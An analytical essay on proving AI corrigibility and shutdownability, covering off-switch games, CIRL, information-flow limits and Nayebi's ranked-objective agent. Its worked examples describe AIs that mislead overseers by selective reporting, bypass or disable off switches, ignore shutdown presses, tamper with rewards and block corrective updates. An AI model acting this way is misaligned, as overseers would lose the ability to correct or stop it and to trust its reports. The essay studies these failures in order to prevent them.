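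For a program on a single computer, *off* can mean that the computer has no power, but this definition fails for an agent that delegates. If a purchasing agent has copied itself to a second data centre, scheduled a job for midnight and asked a contractor to sign a lease on Friday, all three will go ahead even after someone halts the main process. Requiring everything to end at once could be dangerous, because the midnight job might be needed to close a valve. A better definition would state for each delegated task whether a shutdown cancels it, lets it finish or hands it to the backup controller. A gatekeeper makes this easier because it approves every output and can therefore keep a register of the tasks the AI has started. *Off* can then mean that every task on the register has been cancelled, finished or handed over as specified.

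The parts of the world model that represent the overseer and the shutdown command do not all need the same rigour. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5, where level 5 means that the specification holds in every possible world, so no world model is needed. They suggest that engineers might reach level 5 for a system's sensors, but not for social phenomena. Models of a wire and a power supply can therefore be far more reliable than a model of the overseer.

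### Informing and manipulating

A good specification lets the AI warn the overseer about a fault but forbids it to talk her out of reacting to one. Requiring the AI's statements to be true is not enough, because it can still mislead her by omitting facts. Suppose three of the ten sensors on a turbine show abnormal vibration, and the overseer would stop the turbine if she saw all ten readings. If the AI reports only the seven normal ones, it says nothing false, but she leaves the turbine running.

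The two reports leave the overseer with different beliefs. A model that records only messages and button presses cannot represent this difference. It also needs variables for the facts and for her beliefs about them, and a rule for how messages change those beliefs.

With these in place, we could say that a message informs her if it moves her decision towards the one she would make knowing all the relevant facts in the model, and manipulates her if it moves her decision away. This classifies both turbine reports correctly. But it also counts an invented story as informing her if the story frightens her into the right decision, and most people would still call that manipulation. We could also require her beliefs to become more accurate, but then the proof would depend even more on a theory of how she thinks.

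### Whether anyone can identify the press event

A critic objected that proofs like Holtman's apply only to a known environment, in which someone has already identified the event "the button has been pressed" in the agent's world model. The critic added that nobody knows how to identify such events robustly.

Holtman replied that engineers routinely do this for simple binary signals such as stop buttons, both in hand-written models and in learned ones. If the learned model is a black box, they can test it under the conditions in which the agent will work, and then keep the agent in those conditions. He gave the example of an AI that runs a paperclip factory, where the engineers confine the AI to the factory and exclude radically new technology. He accepted that this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. He advised against building an AI that rebuilds its whole way of reasoning.

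The critic also asked how an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 could distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman's agent stops after any press, whatever caused it. Holtman did not trust a learned classifier to tell people from rocks in every future emergency, and he preferred to risk an occasional needless stop. This seems the right choice when a backup controller can take over with little disruption.

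Carey gives an example in which a learned model lacks the event. An AI carries out a human's suggestions for a trial period and then checks whether its model would have predicted them. The human always suggests the better of two actions, but the model treats both as the same action, so it appears to predict her perfectly. After the trial, whenever the AI chooses this action, it performs the worse version. If the better version is shutting down, the AI will permanently ignore shutdown orders, even though its model passed the check.

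Guaranteed safe AI avoids part of the problem because the verifier's world model is separate from the AI. Engineers can add a variable for the button to that model, and a gatekeeper can act on it without knowing how the AI represents buttons. The objection is therefore weak against a proof that the machine stops after a press, but much stronger against a proof that the overseer decided freely, because engineers cannot detect a free decision directly, as they can a button press.

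### Proving a property for every possible human

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an interpretable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model, which specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier has to prove that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. An individual behaviour can still include chance.

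This works very well for obedience. Suppose the overseer can press or not press the button at each of three steps, which gives eight possible sequences. If the verifier shows that the machine stops in time after a press in all eight, the proof doesn't depend on how likely each sequence is or what leads to it. The proof covers an overseer who is asleep, drunk or being blackmailed. It also covers one whom the AI has deceived, in the sense that the machine will still stop if she presses the button.

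But it does not show whether the AI changed the chance that she would press. The influence clause uses the difference between two such chances, and in the earlier example we could calculate them only by assuming how likely she was to press at each step. Without those assumptions, we cannot evaluate the clause.

Restating the clause without probabilities, by comparing only what can happen under the two policies, would still allow the false report. Under either policy, the overseer might press at the first, second or third step, or never.

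Alternatively, we could let the set contain every rule by which a person might turn what she sees into a decision, and require that the AI make no difference to the decision under any of them. One such rule is to press the button if and only if the report contains the word "stable". Under this rule, an AI that uses the word when the baseline does not would change the decision. Any difference in wording changes the decision under at least one rule in the set, so the AI passes only if it shows her exactly what the baseline would have shown her. This forbids even a useful warning that the baseline would not have given, whereas the first version allows any manipulation that leaves the button working.

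### Three ways to limit influence

One solution is to restore some probabilities by giving the model a *set of probability distributions*, each describing a possible overseer, instead of a single probability. We might assume that no report changes any overseer's chance of pressing at any step by more than 0.01. Over three steps, the AI can then change the overall chance by at most 0.03, which satisfies the influence clause with a limit of 0.05.

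The verifier has to assume the same overseer under both policies when it compares them. Suppose the set includes overseers whose chance of pressing the shutdown button at each step ranges from 0.05 to 0.15. Over three steps, the chance of at least one press ranges from 0.143 to 0.386. If the verifier compared the lowest figure under one policy with the highest under the other, it would find a difference of 0.243 even if the AI had no influence on whether the overseer pressed the button.

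The main weakness of this approach is its assumption about how far reports can sway people. Engineers might estimate this limit from experiments, but a very capable AI could find more persuasive wording that nobody tested. The actual overseer would then be easier to sway than the proof assumes, so the proof would not apply to them.

An *information-flow condition*, like the one that stops an attacker from learning a key by timing a program, needs no such estimate. It requires that the overseer see the same things whatever the AI does. Her decision at the first step depends only on what she has seen and on things the AI can't affect, such as her mood. Both are the same whichever policy the AI follows, so her decision is too. The same argument applies at each later step. The result holds for every possible overseer and requires no probabilities.

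Taken literally, this condition forbids useful work, because a grid controller that changes the voltage or the price of electricity changes things she can see. A weaker version applies only to reports, which a separate, trusted system writes from sensor readings and the AI cannot alter. This prevents the AI from giving the overseer false or selective reports. However, she no longer hears about anything the AI understands that the simpler system does not, and the AI can still influence her through the state of the grid, as it did by postponing maintenance on the backup plants.

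Engineers can also *restrict the channel* between the AI and the overseer. Suppose the AI may show her only a green, amber or red light once a day. The specification can define when each colour is correct, for instance by requiring red whenever vibration exceeds a threshold, and a verifier can check this rule from a record of a single run. Nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for a hundred words of free text. With this channel, however, the overseer can't ask why the light is red, and the AI might keep the vibration just below the threshold. The channel also still allows 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, different sequences in a 30-day month, and one wrong green light may keep her from pressing the shutdown button.

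Using separate reports and a narrow channel together looks practical for a power grid, but is no use for an assistant that people want to talk to. Engineers would instead have to rely on a limit to how far conversation can sway people, and it is hard to see how they could justify one for an AI more persuasive than any they have tested.

### The human as a source of information

These methods all try to keep the AI from affecting the overseer's decision. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) instead makes that decision useful to the AI. CIRL is a game in which the human and the AI share a reward function that only the human knows. Playing well involves the human teaching and the AI learning, so an order to stop can give the AI information about its own goal.

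*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without consulting the human, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | She presses the switch | She lets it proceed |
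|---|---|---|
| Bypass her and act | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a purchasing agent is thinking of moving a factory to a new supplier. It believes that the move is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The human knows the supplier and will stop a bad move. The agent's options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
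- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.

The agent therefore waits. In general, its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot proceed when the action is worth U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is that of the better alternative. In the example, Δ = 8 − 4 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. This is because free information never makes a good decision-maker worse off on average.

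The incentive weakens if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the move is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12e, so it is better than acting only if e is less than one third. With e = 0.4, waiting is worth 3.2, and the agent bypasses her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think bypassing the human is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

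Their own analysis of mistakes is more realistic, because it makes them rarer when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

The term π′(U) measures how strongly the overseer's decision responds to the value of the action, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has a stronger incentive to wait if it is uncertain and her decisions track her interests, and a weaker one if it is confident and she often overrules it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops these assumptions about beliefs and mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

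The result also depends on modelling the human as someone who chooses for reasons. Suppose the purchasing agent believes that the human lets it proceed 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the move is good. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is less than acting at once. The earlier model of an overseer who presses with probability 0.1 at every step has the same limitation. Such a model is adequate for calculating whether the AI changed the chance of a press, but it gives the AI no reason to respect a press.

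Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their game can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. A robot with another source may disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. For example, if the purchasing agent could learn the truth about the supplier from the company's files, bypassing the human would be worth 8, while waiting for a human who makes the wrong decision one time in ten would be worth 6.8. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of another source as a third condition for deference, alongside the robot having well-calibrated uncertainty and the human being rational enough.

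### When the AI is wrong about its goal

These results assume that the robot assigns some probability to the true reward function. Carey's game with a sign error shows what can happen when it doesn't. The risky action in that game is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The faulty AI calculates its value as 2 + 52θ instead.

Suppose the human tells this AI that θ = 1, which means that the risky action would reduce her utility by 50. The AI believes her and concludes that the action is worth 54. If she told it that θ = 0, it would value the action at 2, which is still more than the cautious action's 1, so nothing she can tell it about θ will change its choice. The AI is uncertain about its goal and learns from her, but the true goal is not among the possibilities it considers.

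Carey notes that a mistaken prior (the AI's initial estimate of the probabilities) can cause the same problem. Suppose the purchasing agent believes that one move in a thousand is bad, when the true figure is one in five. It also believes, correctly, that the human makes the wrong decision 1 per cent of the time. It calculates that acting at once is worth 9.97 and waiting is worth 9.89, so it bypasses her. With the true probabilities, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7.88.

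If she did press the switch, the agent would calculate a 91 per cent chance that she had made a mistake, and it would still value the move at about 7.3. So it would have a reason to ignore the press, even though it understands exactly what she wants it to do.

Designers can't avoid this simply by making the AI extremely uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI that is too uncertain loses value because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing, and that the loss grows with the number of available actions. Carey argues that, to be corrigible in this way, an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. Considering every possible world and set of values is computationally intractable, so designers would have to use approximations, any of which could contain a mistake. This is a serious objection to relying on CIRL alone, because CIRL gives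 the AI the least incentive to accept shutdown when it is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to be able to shut it down.

### When the AI knows things the human does not

An AI with the right goal may also avoid shutdown. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a human and an AI that share the same payoff but have different information. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works on only one of them, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

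| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks her first, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is 1.

The pair can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The four outcomes are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal strategy. The AI acts without asking the human half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same goal.

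They also prove that the AI can always defer to the human without loss if she knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. The second case is a problem for oversight of very capable systems, because they may have more sensors than their overseers and process information faster.

Giving the human more information can leave her in control less often, even when it raises the expected payoff. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks the human when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full version number, the AI runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

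Communication can have similar effects. If the AI can tell the overseer everything it has observed, it can always defer to her without loss. With a limited channel, however, one extra message can change the AI's best strategy from always asking to almost never asking. This matters for the traffic-light reports because a channel's width can affect whether the AI defers, as well as how much it can manipulate. If a gatekeeper forces the AI to wait for approval, the AI's incentive to defer matters less, but the overseer may still be unable to understand what she is approving.

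Garber and colleagues also consider a human who fails to treat the AI's decision to ask as evidence. Giving her more information can then lower the payoff she shares with the AI, so an AI that chose what she could see might prefer to show her less, which would benefit her, at least as measured by that payoff.

Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human could be harmful even though it gives her the best result on average in the model, because the model's payoff may not capture everything she cares about. This argument is convincing for a shutdown button, which is supposed to protect people when the model's payoff is wrong. They acknowledge that their examples may not be typical of real situations, but the examples do show that shared goals and a rational human are not enough to guarantee deference.

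### Verifying a specification inside the game

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could prove safety specifications about an AI within a CIRL game. They write that a natural choice would be to prove that the AI is beneficial to the human. Another possibility would be to prove that it never bypasses her when it could wait. Requirements about shutdown can be stated only if the game includes the relevant moves. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a variable for shutdown and moves by which the robot can block or cause it.

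Such a proof can still allow for uncertainty about the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend studying robots whose behaviour works for a class of human policies, which would combine the game with the nondeterministic approach. In the purchasing example, a verifier could prove that waiting is the best choice for every overseer who makes the wrong decision at most 30 per cent of the time. At a 30 per cent error rate, the worst case, waiting is worth 8 − 12 × 0.3 = 4.4, compared with 4 for acting.

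This is a better theorem than one about a single imaginary human, but it still relies on several assumptions about her. It requires an upper limit on her mistakes that still holds after the AI has talked to her. The calculation also assumes that she knows whether the move is good and that asking her carries no penalty. If waiting carried a penalty of 0.5, an overseer who was wrong 30 per cent of the time would no longer be worth asking, since waiting would be worth only 3.9.

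The proof also assumes that the human has a definite utility function. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a human who cannot compare some options, either because her reasoning is limited or because she has several utility functions. When such a person hesitates to press the button, she may not know what she wants, so the AI would be wrong to read her hesitation as approval.

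The hardest assumption to check is how the overseer's actions relate to what she wants. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a CIRL specification may need assumptions about this relationship, and that most kinds of data cannot uniquely identify a person's reward function, even in unlimited amounts. Suppose an overseer presses a button to stop a controller every time it cuts power to a hospital. She may be protecting the hospital, or she may want its power cut and be pressing the button by mistake every time. The record of her presses is the same in both cases, so the second explanation can only be ruled out by an assumption in the model. That assumption is easy to make for a hospital, but much harder when she stops an unfamiliar plan that the AI understands better than she does, because the AI then has to decide whether her press is evidence about its goal or a mistake.

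## Proofs for an agent with ranked safety objectives

If an AI always valued deferring to its overseer more than anything it could gain from its task, it would not need to work out what a press of the off switch means. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, designs such an agent in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, probably the most extensive attempt to prove corrigibility formally. He released the paper in July 2025 and revised it that November. He calls the result "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game".

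### Why a single reward fails

Nayebi begins with an ordinary agent that maximises the total reward it expects, given its beliefs. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each reward count for less the later it comes. Proposition 1 gives this agent three opportunities to go wrong:

- It can switch itself off, after which it receives 0 forever.
- It can tamper with its reward, so that every later reward is a constant more than twice as large as any real one.
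- It can enter catastrophic states, which people want to avoid but which its reward function scores as positive.

Suppose real rewards are at most 1 per step, tampering yields 3 per step, and γ = 0.9. Honest work is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and tampering is worth 30, so the agent tampers. It also refuses to switch itself off whenever continuing is worth more than 0, and it will go through a catastrophe if a large enough reward follows. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five desiderata of Soares and colleagues in every world of this kind.

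Holtman's agent uses its current reward function to judge changes to that function, so it does not satisfy the tampering argument's assumption that the agent values tampered rewards as much as real ones.

Nayebi's agent also maximises a single number, a weighted sum of five objectives. He replies that the weights place safety so far above the task that the sum works like a ranking. This only partly answers the objection, because his agent would still have an incentive to replace the whole sum with something larger if an action allowed it. Proposition 1 does not apply to the design mainly because the game he studies next contains no such action, and because he expects designers to hard-code the objectives.

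### The five objectives

The game is a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the AI have different information. The AI can propose an action and wait for approval, disable the switch and act, or turn itself off. It can also send the human a message. Its objectives, from highest to lowest priority, are:

1. *Deference* scores +1 if the AI waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without asking or turns itself off.
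2. *Switch access* measures how far the AI's move changes the probability that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing. If the move lowers this probability from 0.99 to 0.89, the score is −0.1.
3. *Truthfulness* scores +1 if everything the AI says is true of the world and of its own observations, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact* uses a list of auxiliary measures, each between 0 and 1, such as whether anyone can still turn the AI off and whether its objectives are unchanged. The score is minus the average change in these measures, compared with doing nothing.
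5. *Task reward* is the ordinary value of the outcome, which must lie between −B and B.

The low-impact score extends attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting an agent's side effects, to an AI that cannot see the whole state of the world.

Deferring means only that the AI waits for the human's answer. If she answers "off", the rules of the game shut the AI down, so the AI never has to choose to obey. The objective also penalises the AI for shutting itself down when it finds a dangerous fault in itself. It has to tell the human about the fault and let her decide.

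An AI that says nothing gets full marks for truthfulness, because it has made no false statement. This is vacuous truth again.

Switch access shows how easily such a definition can go wrong. Nayebi first defined the "off" states as all the states that can result when the AI turns itself off or the human answers "off". He then counted the switch as working if the human's answer led to one of those states. This was true by definition, even if someone had cut the cable, so the objective measured nothing. The revised version fixes this by recording separately whether the AI is on or off. It also lets the rest of the world change while the AI does nothing, so the AI does not lose points when a storm damages the switch.

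### How the weights create a ranking

The AI maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where each U is the score for one objective and each α is its weight. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, and they must also satisfy three inequalities, which Nayebi calls weight gaps:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the smallest possible nonzero impact penalty. If c is 0.5 and the task is worth between −10 and 10, the weights 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1 satisfy all three inequalities.

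A purchasing agent with these weights can either place an excellent order without asking or propose it and wait. The table compares the best possible result of acting without asking to the worst possible result of waiting, in which the agent lies, causes the largest impact and gets the worst task outcome.

| Objective | Weight | Act without asking, best case | Wait, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
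| Deference | 100 | −100 | +100 |
| Switch access | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 60 | +60 | −60 |
| Low impact | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| Task reward | 1 | +10 | −10 |
| Total | | −30 | −20 |

Waiting is still better by 10 points. An honest agent that waits and has its order refused does much better, with 100 + 60 = 160 points if a refusal is worth 0. The task reward has a limit, so no order can make up the difference. Without the limit, acting without asking on an order worth 1,000 would bring 960 points, so the agent would bypass the human.

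The ranking is less strict for switch access. No inequality protects α₂, because Nayebi assumes that waiting never damages the switch. But suppose the human approves new wiring that makes the switch 10 percentage points less reliable. The AI would lose 70 × 0.1 = 7 points for switch access but could gain 10 from the task, so it would have a reason to propose the wiring unless the low-impact objective also penalised the change.

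*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* uses a true lexicographic utility for the shutdown problem. This utility ranks outcomes by one number and uses a second only to break ties, so no gain in the second can make up for any loss in the first, however small. A weighted sum achieves this only if every loss in the first number has a minimum size.

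Nayebi suggests rounding impact penalties up to such a minimum. With c = 0.5, any side effect would then carry a 25-point penalty, more than the 20-point difference between the best and worst task outcomes, so the AI would avoid useful work that had even trivial side effects. Alternatively, he suggests ignoring impacts below a threshold, but an AI could then weaken its oversight a little at a time.

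### Exact corrigibility in one round

Theorem 1 states that if the weights satisfy the inequalities, every optimal policy in the one-round game waits for approval, leaves the switch as likely to work as before, tells no lies and has zero measured impact. It also does the task as well as possible within those limits. The theorem doesn't cover the requirement about subagents, which makes sense only over several rounds.

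The proof improves a policy one fault at a time. If a policy sometimes acts without asking, replacing those actions with waiting raises its expected score, as in the table, so the policy was not optimal. The same argument next applies to replacing lies with true statements or silence, and then to replacing high-impact messages with harmless ones.

None of these steps depends on how the human decides. The robot in the original off-switch game bypasses a human who makes too many mistakes, but Nayebi's agent waits even for the toddler in the self-driving car. Nayebi's agent also avoids the problem that Garber and colleagues found with hidden information. In their operating-system example, the best strategy sometimes skips asking and earns 7/4 on average, but Nayebi's agent always asks. If it can tell the human which code it has, she always makes the right choice, and the average is (3 + 0 +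 0 + 5)/4 = 2. If it cannot tell her, the average is 1, so always asking lowers the average by 3/4.

The theorem assumes that the AI can always find a true message with no measured impact. This assumption is a problem when the approved action has side effects. If a useful order changes the auxiliary measures by 0.5 on average, the AI loses 25 points when the human approves the order and gains at most 20 from the task, so it would prefer true statements that persuade her to refuse.

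Selective honesty is a more serious problem. In the last step of the proof, the AI chooses the remaining message with the highest expected task reward, given how the human will respond. Suppose three of the turbine's ten sensors are abnormal, and the AI's task reward is 10 for keeping the turbine running and 0 for stopping it. If the AI reports all ten readings, the overseer stops the turbine and the AI gets 160 points. If it reports only the seven normal ones, she lets the turbine run and the AI gets 170, even though she can still reach a working switch and the AI has said nothing false.

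Nayebi responds that the low-impact objective blocks true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. It can block them if the auxiliary measures include the turbine's condition. But designers then have to list everything a misleading report might damage, and they cannot use the theorem to check whether the list is complete.

Theorem 1 also doesn't show that a corrigible AI is good for people. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other. If an action is worth −2 to the overseer, shutdown is worth −1 and she approves everything, a corrigible AI leaves her with −2. An AI that disables the off switch and does something useful benefits her without being corrigible. To guarantee a benefit of at least 0, Nayebi borrows the conditions of vigilance and caution from *Human Control*. He assumes that the human is vigilant, whereas *Human Control* requires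 the AI's policy to ensure it.

### Learned objectives and imperfect planning

Theorem 2 allows for two kinds of error. The model error, ε_model, is the largest difference between the true weighted sum and the version the AI has learned. The planning error, ε_ctrl, is how far the AI's policy falls short of the best possible score. The theorem states that

P(violation) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

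A violation means the AI acts without approval, turns itself off, lies or causes a measured impact. The Δs are the safety margins that the weights create for deference, truthfulness and low impact. In the example, these margins are 10, 50 and 5, so the second bracket is 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.32. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of a violation is at most 0.05 × 0.32 = 1.6 per cent.

The paper's abstract describes each objective as learned to mean-squared error ε, which is an average. But the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history of the game, and a small average does not provide one. Suppose a learned truthfulness score is wrong in one history out of 10,000, where it gives a lie +1 instead of −1. The mean-squared error is 4/10,000 = 0.0004, but in that history the weighted sum is wrong by 2 × 60 = 120, and the bound on violations becomes 480 × 0.32, or more than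 15,000 per cent.

No choice of weights solves this, because a lie that the AI mistakes for the truth creates an error of 2α₃, while the margin for truthfulness is always less than 2α₃. That term alone puts the bound above 400 per cent. The guarantee is informative only if the AI's learned scores never lead it to confuse a lie with the truth, or acting with waiting, in any history that the model allows.

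The average error can limit the worst error if every history is common enough in the test data. If each history has a probability of at least one in a million, guaranteeing that the error in the weighted sum is at most 0.01 for every history requires a mean-squared error of at most 0.01² × 0.000001, or 10⁻¹⁰.

The planning error is also hard to measure, because Nayebi defines it by the true objectives. An AI that perfectly optimises flawed learned objectives may still have a large planning error. The proof can be adapted to define this error by the learned objectives instead, with 2ε_model in place of 4ε_model. Even then, one undetected lie makes the bound useless.

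### Many rounds and new agents

Theorem 3 extends the result to a fixed number of rounds, T. In each round the AI may also create other agents. It assumes that:

- the discount factor γ is below 1;
- the learned reward for a round is never wrong by more than ε_model, whatever has happened before;
- the AI's total discounted score is within ε_ctrl of the best possible;
- every agent it creates inherits the five objectives exactly;
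- each safety margin is greater than ε₀ = 2γM/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is a limit on the reward in any round.

The last condition ensures that nothing the AI could gain or lose in later rounds outweighs a violation now. Under these assumptions,

P(any violation in T rounds) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here C is the sum of 1/(Δ − ε₀) over the three margins. If both errors are zero, the AI never commits a violation.

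The condition on the margins can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/11, which makes the agent extremely short-sighted. Nayebi writes that suitable weights exist for discount factors up to one third in the best case, but he considers the margins separately. Raising a low weight requires raising the weights above it, which increases M. If the smallest margin is m, then α₄ must be at least m, α₂ and α₃ must be greater than m, and α₁ must be greater than 2m. M is therefore greater than 5m, and substituting this into the condition m > 2γM/(1 − γ) gives γ < 1/11.

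Such an agent values a reward two rounds away at less than 1 per cent of the same reward now. This is an extreme case of Thornley's trade-off between patience and shutdownability. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards (capping their size) but does not show that the safety margins would still hold.

The bound also deteriorates quickly with the number of rounds. Take γ = 0.05, weights of 103, 52, 51, 50 and 1, a task worth between −1 and 1, and an impact penalty of either 0 or 1. The margins are then 52, 50 and 48, ε₀ is about 27, and C is about 0.13. Suppose the AI plans perfectly and its learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.00024, about a millionth of M. The limit on the chance of a violation is:

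| Rounds | Limit on the chance of any violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013% |
| 2 | 0.28% |
| 3 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 111% |

After four rounds the bound no longer rules anything out. The bound grows in proportion to the errors and exponentially with the number of rounds, since each extra round multiplies the last term by 1/γ, which is more than 11.

The cause is discounting. This AI gives a violation in the fourth round only 0.05³ of the weight it would give one now, so a plan can be almost optimal overall without guarding against it. If we assumed more strongly that the plan was equally close to optimal from every later point onwards, the limit would grow by only 0.013 percentage points per round and reach about 13 per cent after a thousand rounds.

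Theorem 3 also includes two claims about people's control and welfare. Nayebi measures the gradual loss of control on a meter from 0 to 1. He shows that if there are no violations, the chance that the meter ever exceeds λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.5 and ten rounds, that upper limit is 98.8 per cent, which is a weak guarantee. The proof also assumes that no action raises the expected loss of control above what it would be if the AI did nothing, although none of the five objectives refers to the meter.

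The welfare claim is that people do at least as well as if they had shut the AI down immediately. This requires the expected task reward in every safe round to be at least B. But B is also the most any round can yield, so the guarantee applies only if every safe round has the best possible result and neither kind of error occurs.

The requirement on new agents holds by assumption, because the action that creates an agent copies the five objectives into it. This prevents an AI from using that action to build a successor without them, but not from helping a contractor train a model elsewhere.

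The paper is also unclear about how the safety objectives are scored after shutdown. If the AI earns no points for deference once it is off, then shutdown means it loses all the points it would have earned by waiting in later rounds. It would then have a new reason to choose true statements that keep it running. Designers could remove that reason by awarding full points for deference after shutdown.

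### What the learned objectives measure

Engineers would have to train scoring systems that stand in for "deferred", "truthful" and "low impact". In the first version of the paper, Nayebi calls what remains "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization" and suggests ways to score a language model:

- For deference, use the probability that it produces the token that ends its output.
- For switch access, estimate its causal influence on whether people can reach the switch.
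- For truthfulness, check its statements against retrieved documents.
- For low impact, measure changes in the model's internal representations.
- For the task, use the reward that developers already train from human feedback.

These stand-ins can miss the property they are supposed to measure. A purchasing agent can place an order without permission and then promptly end its output. Retrieved documents can help check a claim about history, but not a report on a turbine that only the AI has inspected.

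The problem of defining corrigibility has therefore become one of measuring its parts accurately. This is progress, because engineers can test and improve each measure separately. But calling the task ordinary understates its difficulty, because ordinary machine learning aims for good average performance, while the theorems require scores that are never badly wrong. The AI also searches for the actions that score highest, and some may score highly because the measure is wrong. The 2026 version is more cautious and states that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

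Even with perfect measures, the agent would be hard to use because it asks for approval before every action. Nobody could review every request from a controller that acts ten times a second, and an overseer who approved them all automatically would be the same as the one in Nayebi's example of a corrigible AI that does harm.

### Criticism and experiments

Criticism of the design has so far come mainly from online discussion. One commenter argued that an agent with strictly ranked objectives will in practice consider only the top one, because if it is even slightly uncertain about its future deference, a one-in-a-billion improvement in deference outranks the whole task. Nayebi answered that the safety objectives apply to single steps, so the AI fully satisfies deference in each round just by waiting and can't gain more by doing anything else. The commenter accepted that the formalism achieves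 this, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that is short-sighted about safety in the right way.

The concern is justified, because Theorem 3 adds up all five objectives over time. Suppose an AI with the weights 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1 has a discount factor of 0.9. It predicts that a software update will make it act without asking in each of the next three rounds. If it blocks the update without permission, it loses 200 points for deference and at most another 120 for switch access and impact. But it avoids the three later violations, which would lose it 200 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 488 points. The AI therefore blocks the update, resisting correction to stay deferential in later rounds. With a discount factor below 1/11, the later violations would lose it less than 20 points, so it would leave the update alone.

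Another commenter wanted the core objectives to include keeping humanity alive, since people must be alive to correct an AI. Nayebi replied that designers could add this to the auxiliary measures for low impact, or place it under switch access. The commenter doubted that low impact ranked high enough. With the example weights, the penalty is 120 points for one lie and at most 50 for impact, so the AI would accept any catastrophe it could avert only by lying.

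Neither version of the paper reports an experiment, and there appears to be no public implementation of the five-objective agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests a different construction, which changes an agent's goal so that it accepts updates. In a small simulated world, agents with the transformed goal usually accepted shutdown, while agents with several standard alternatives almost never behaved as intended. In a second test, on whether a fruit-collecting agent would accept a new goal, the transformation came closest to the intended behaviour, but large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well. Prompting language models to pursue a transformed goal also greatly reduced incorrigible behaviour. These results show that some formal constructions can be implemented, but they are not evidence for Nayebi's theorems.

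### A proof about a design

Nayebi's theorems apply only to agents that exactly or nearly maximise his weighted sum, unlike a gatekeeper's check on outputs. In a January 2026 talk on the paper, he said he deliberately restricts the class of agents by specifying their objectives, because no general filter can decide whether every possible agent is safe.

To use Theorem 1 as a certificate, a verifier would have to prove that a particular AI belongs to this class. Neural networks make this difficult, as they do for Holtman's proof. Training a network on the five scores does not prove that it pursues them.

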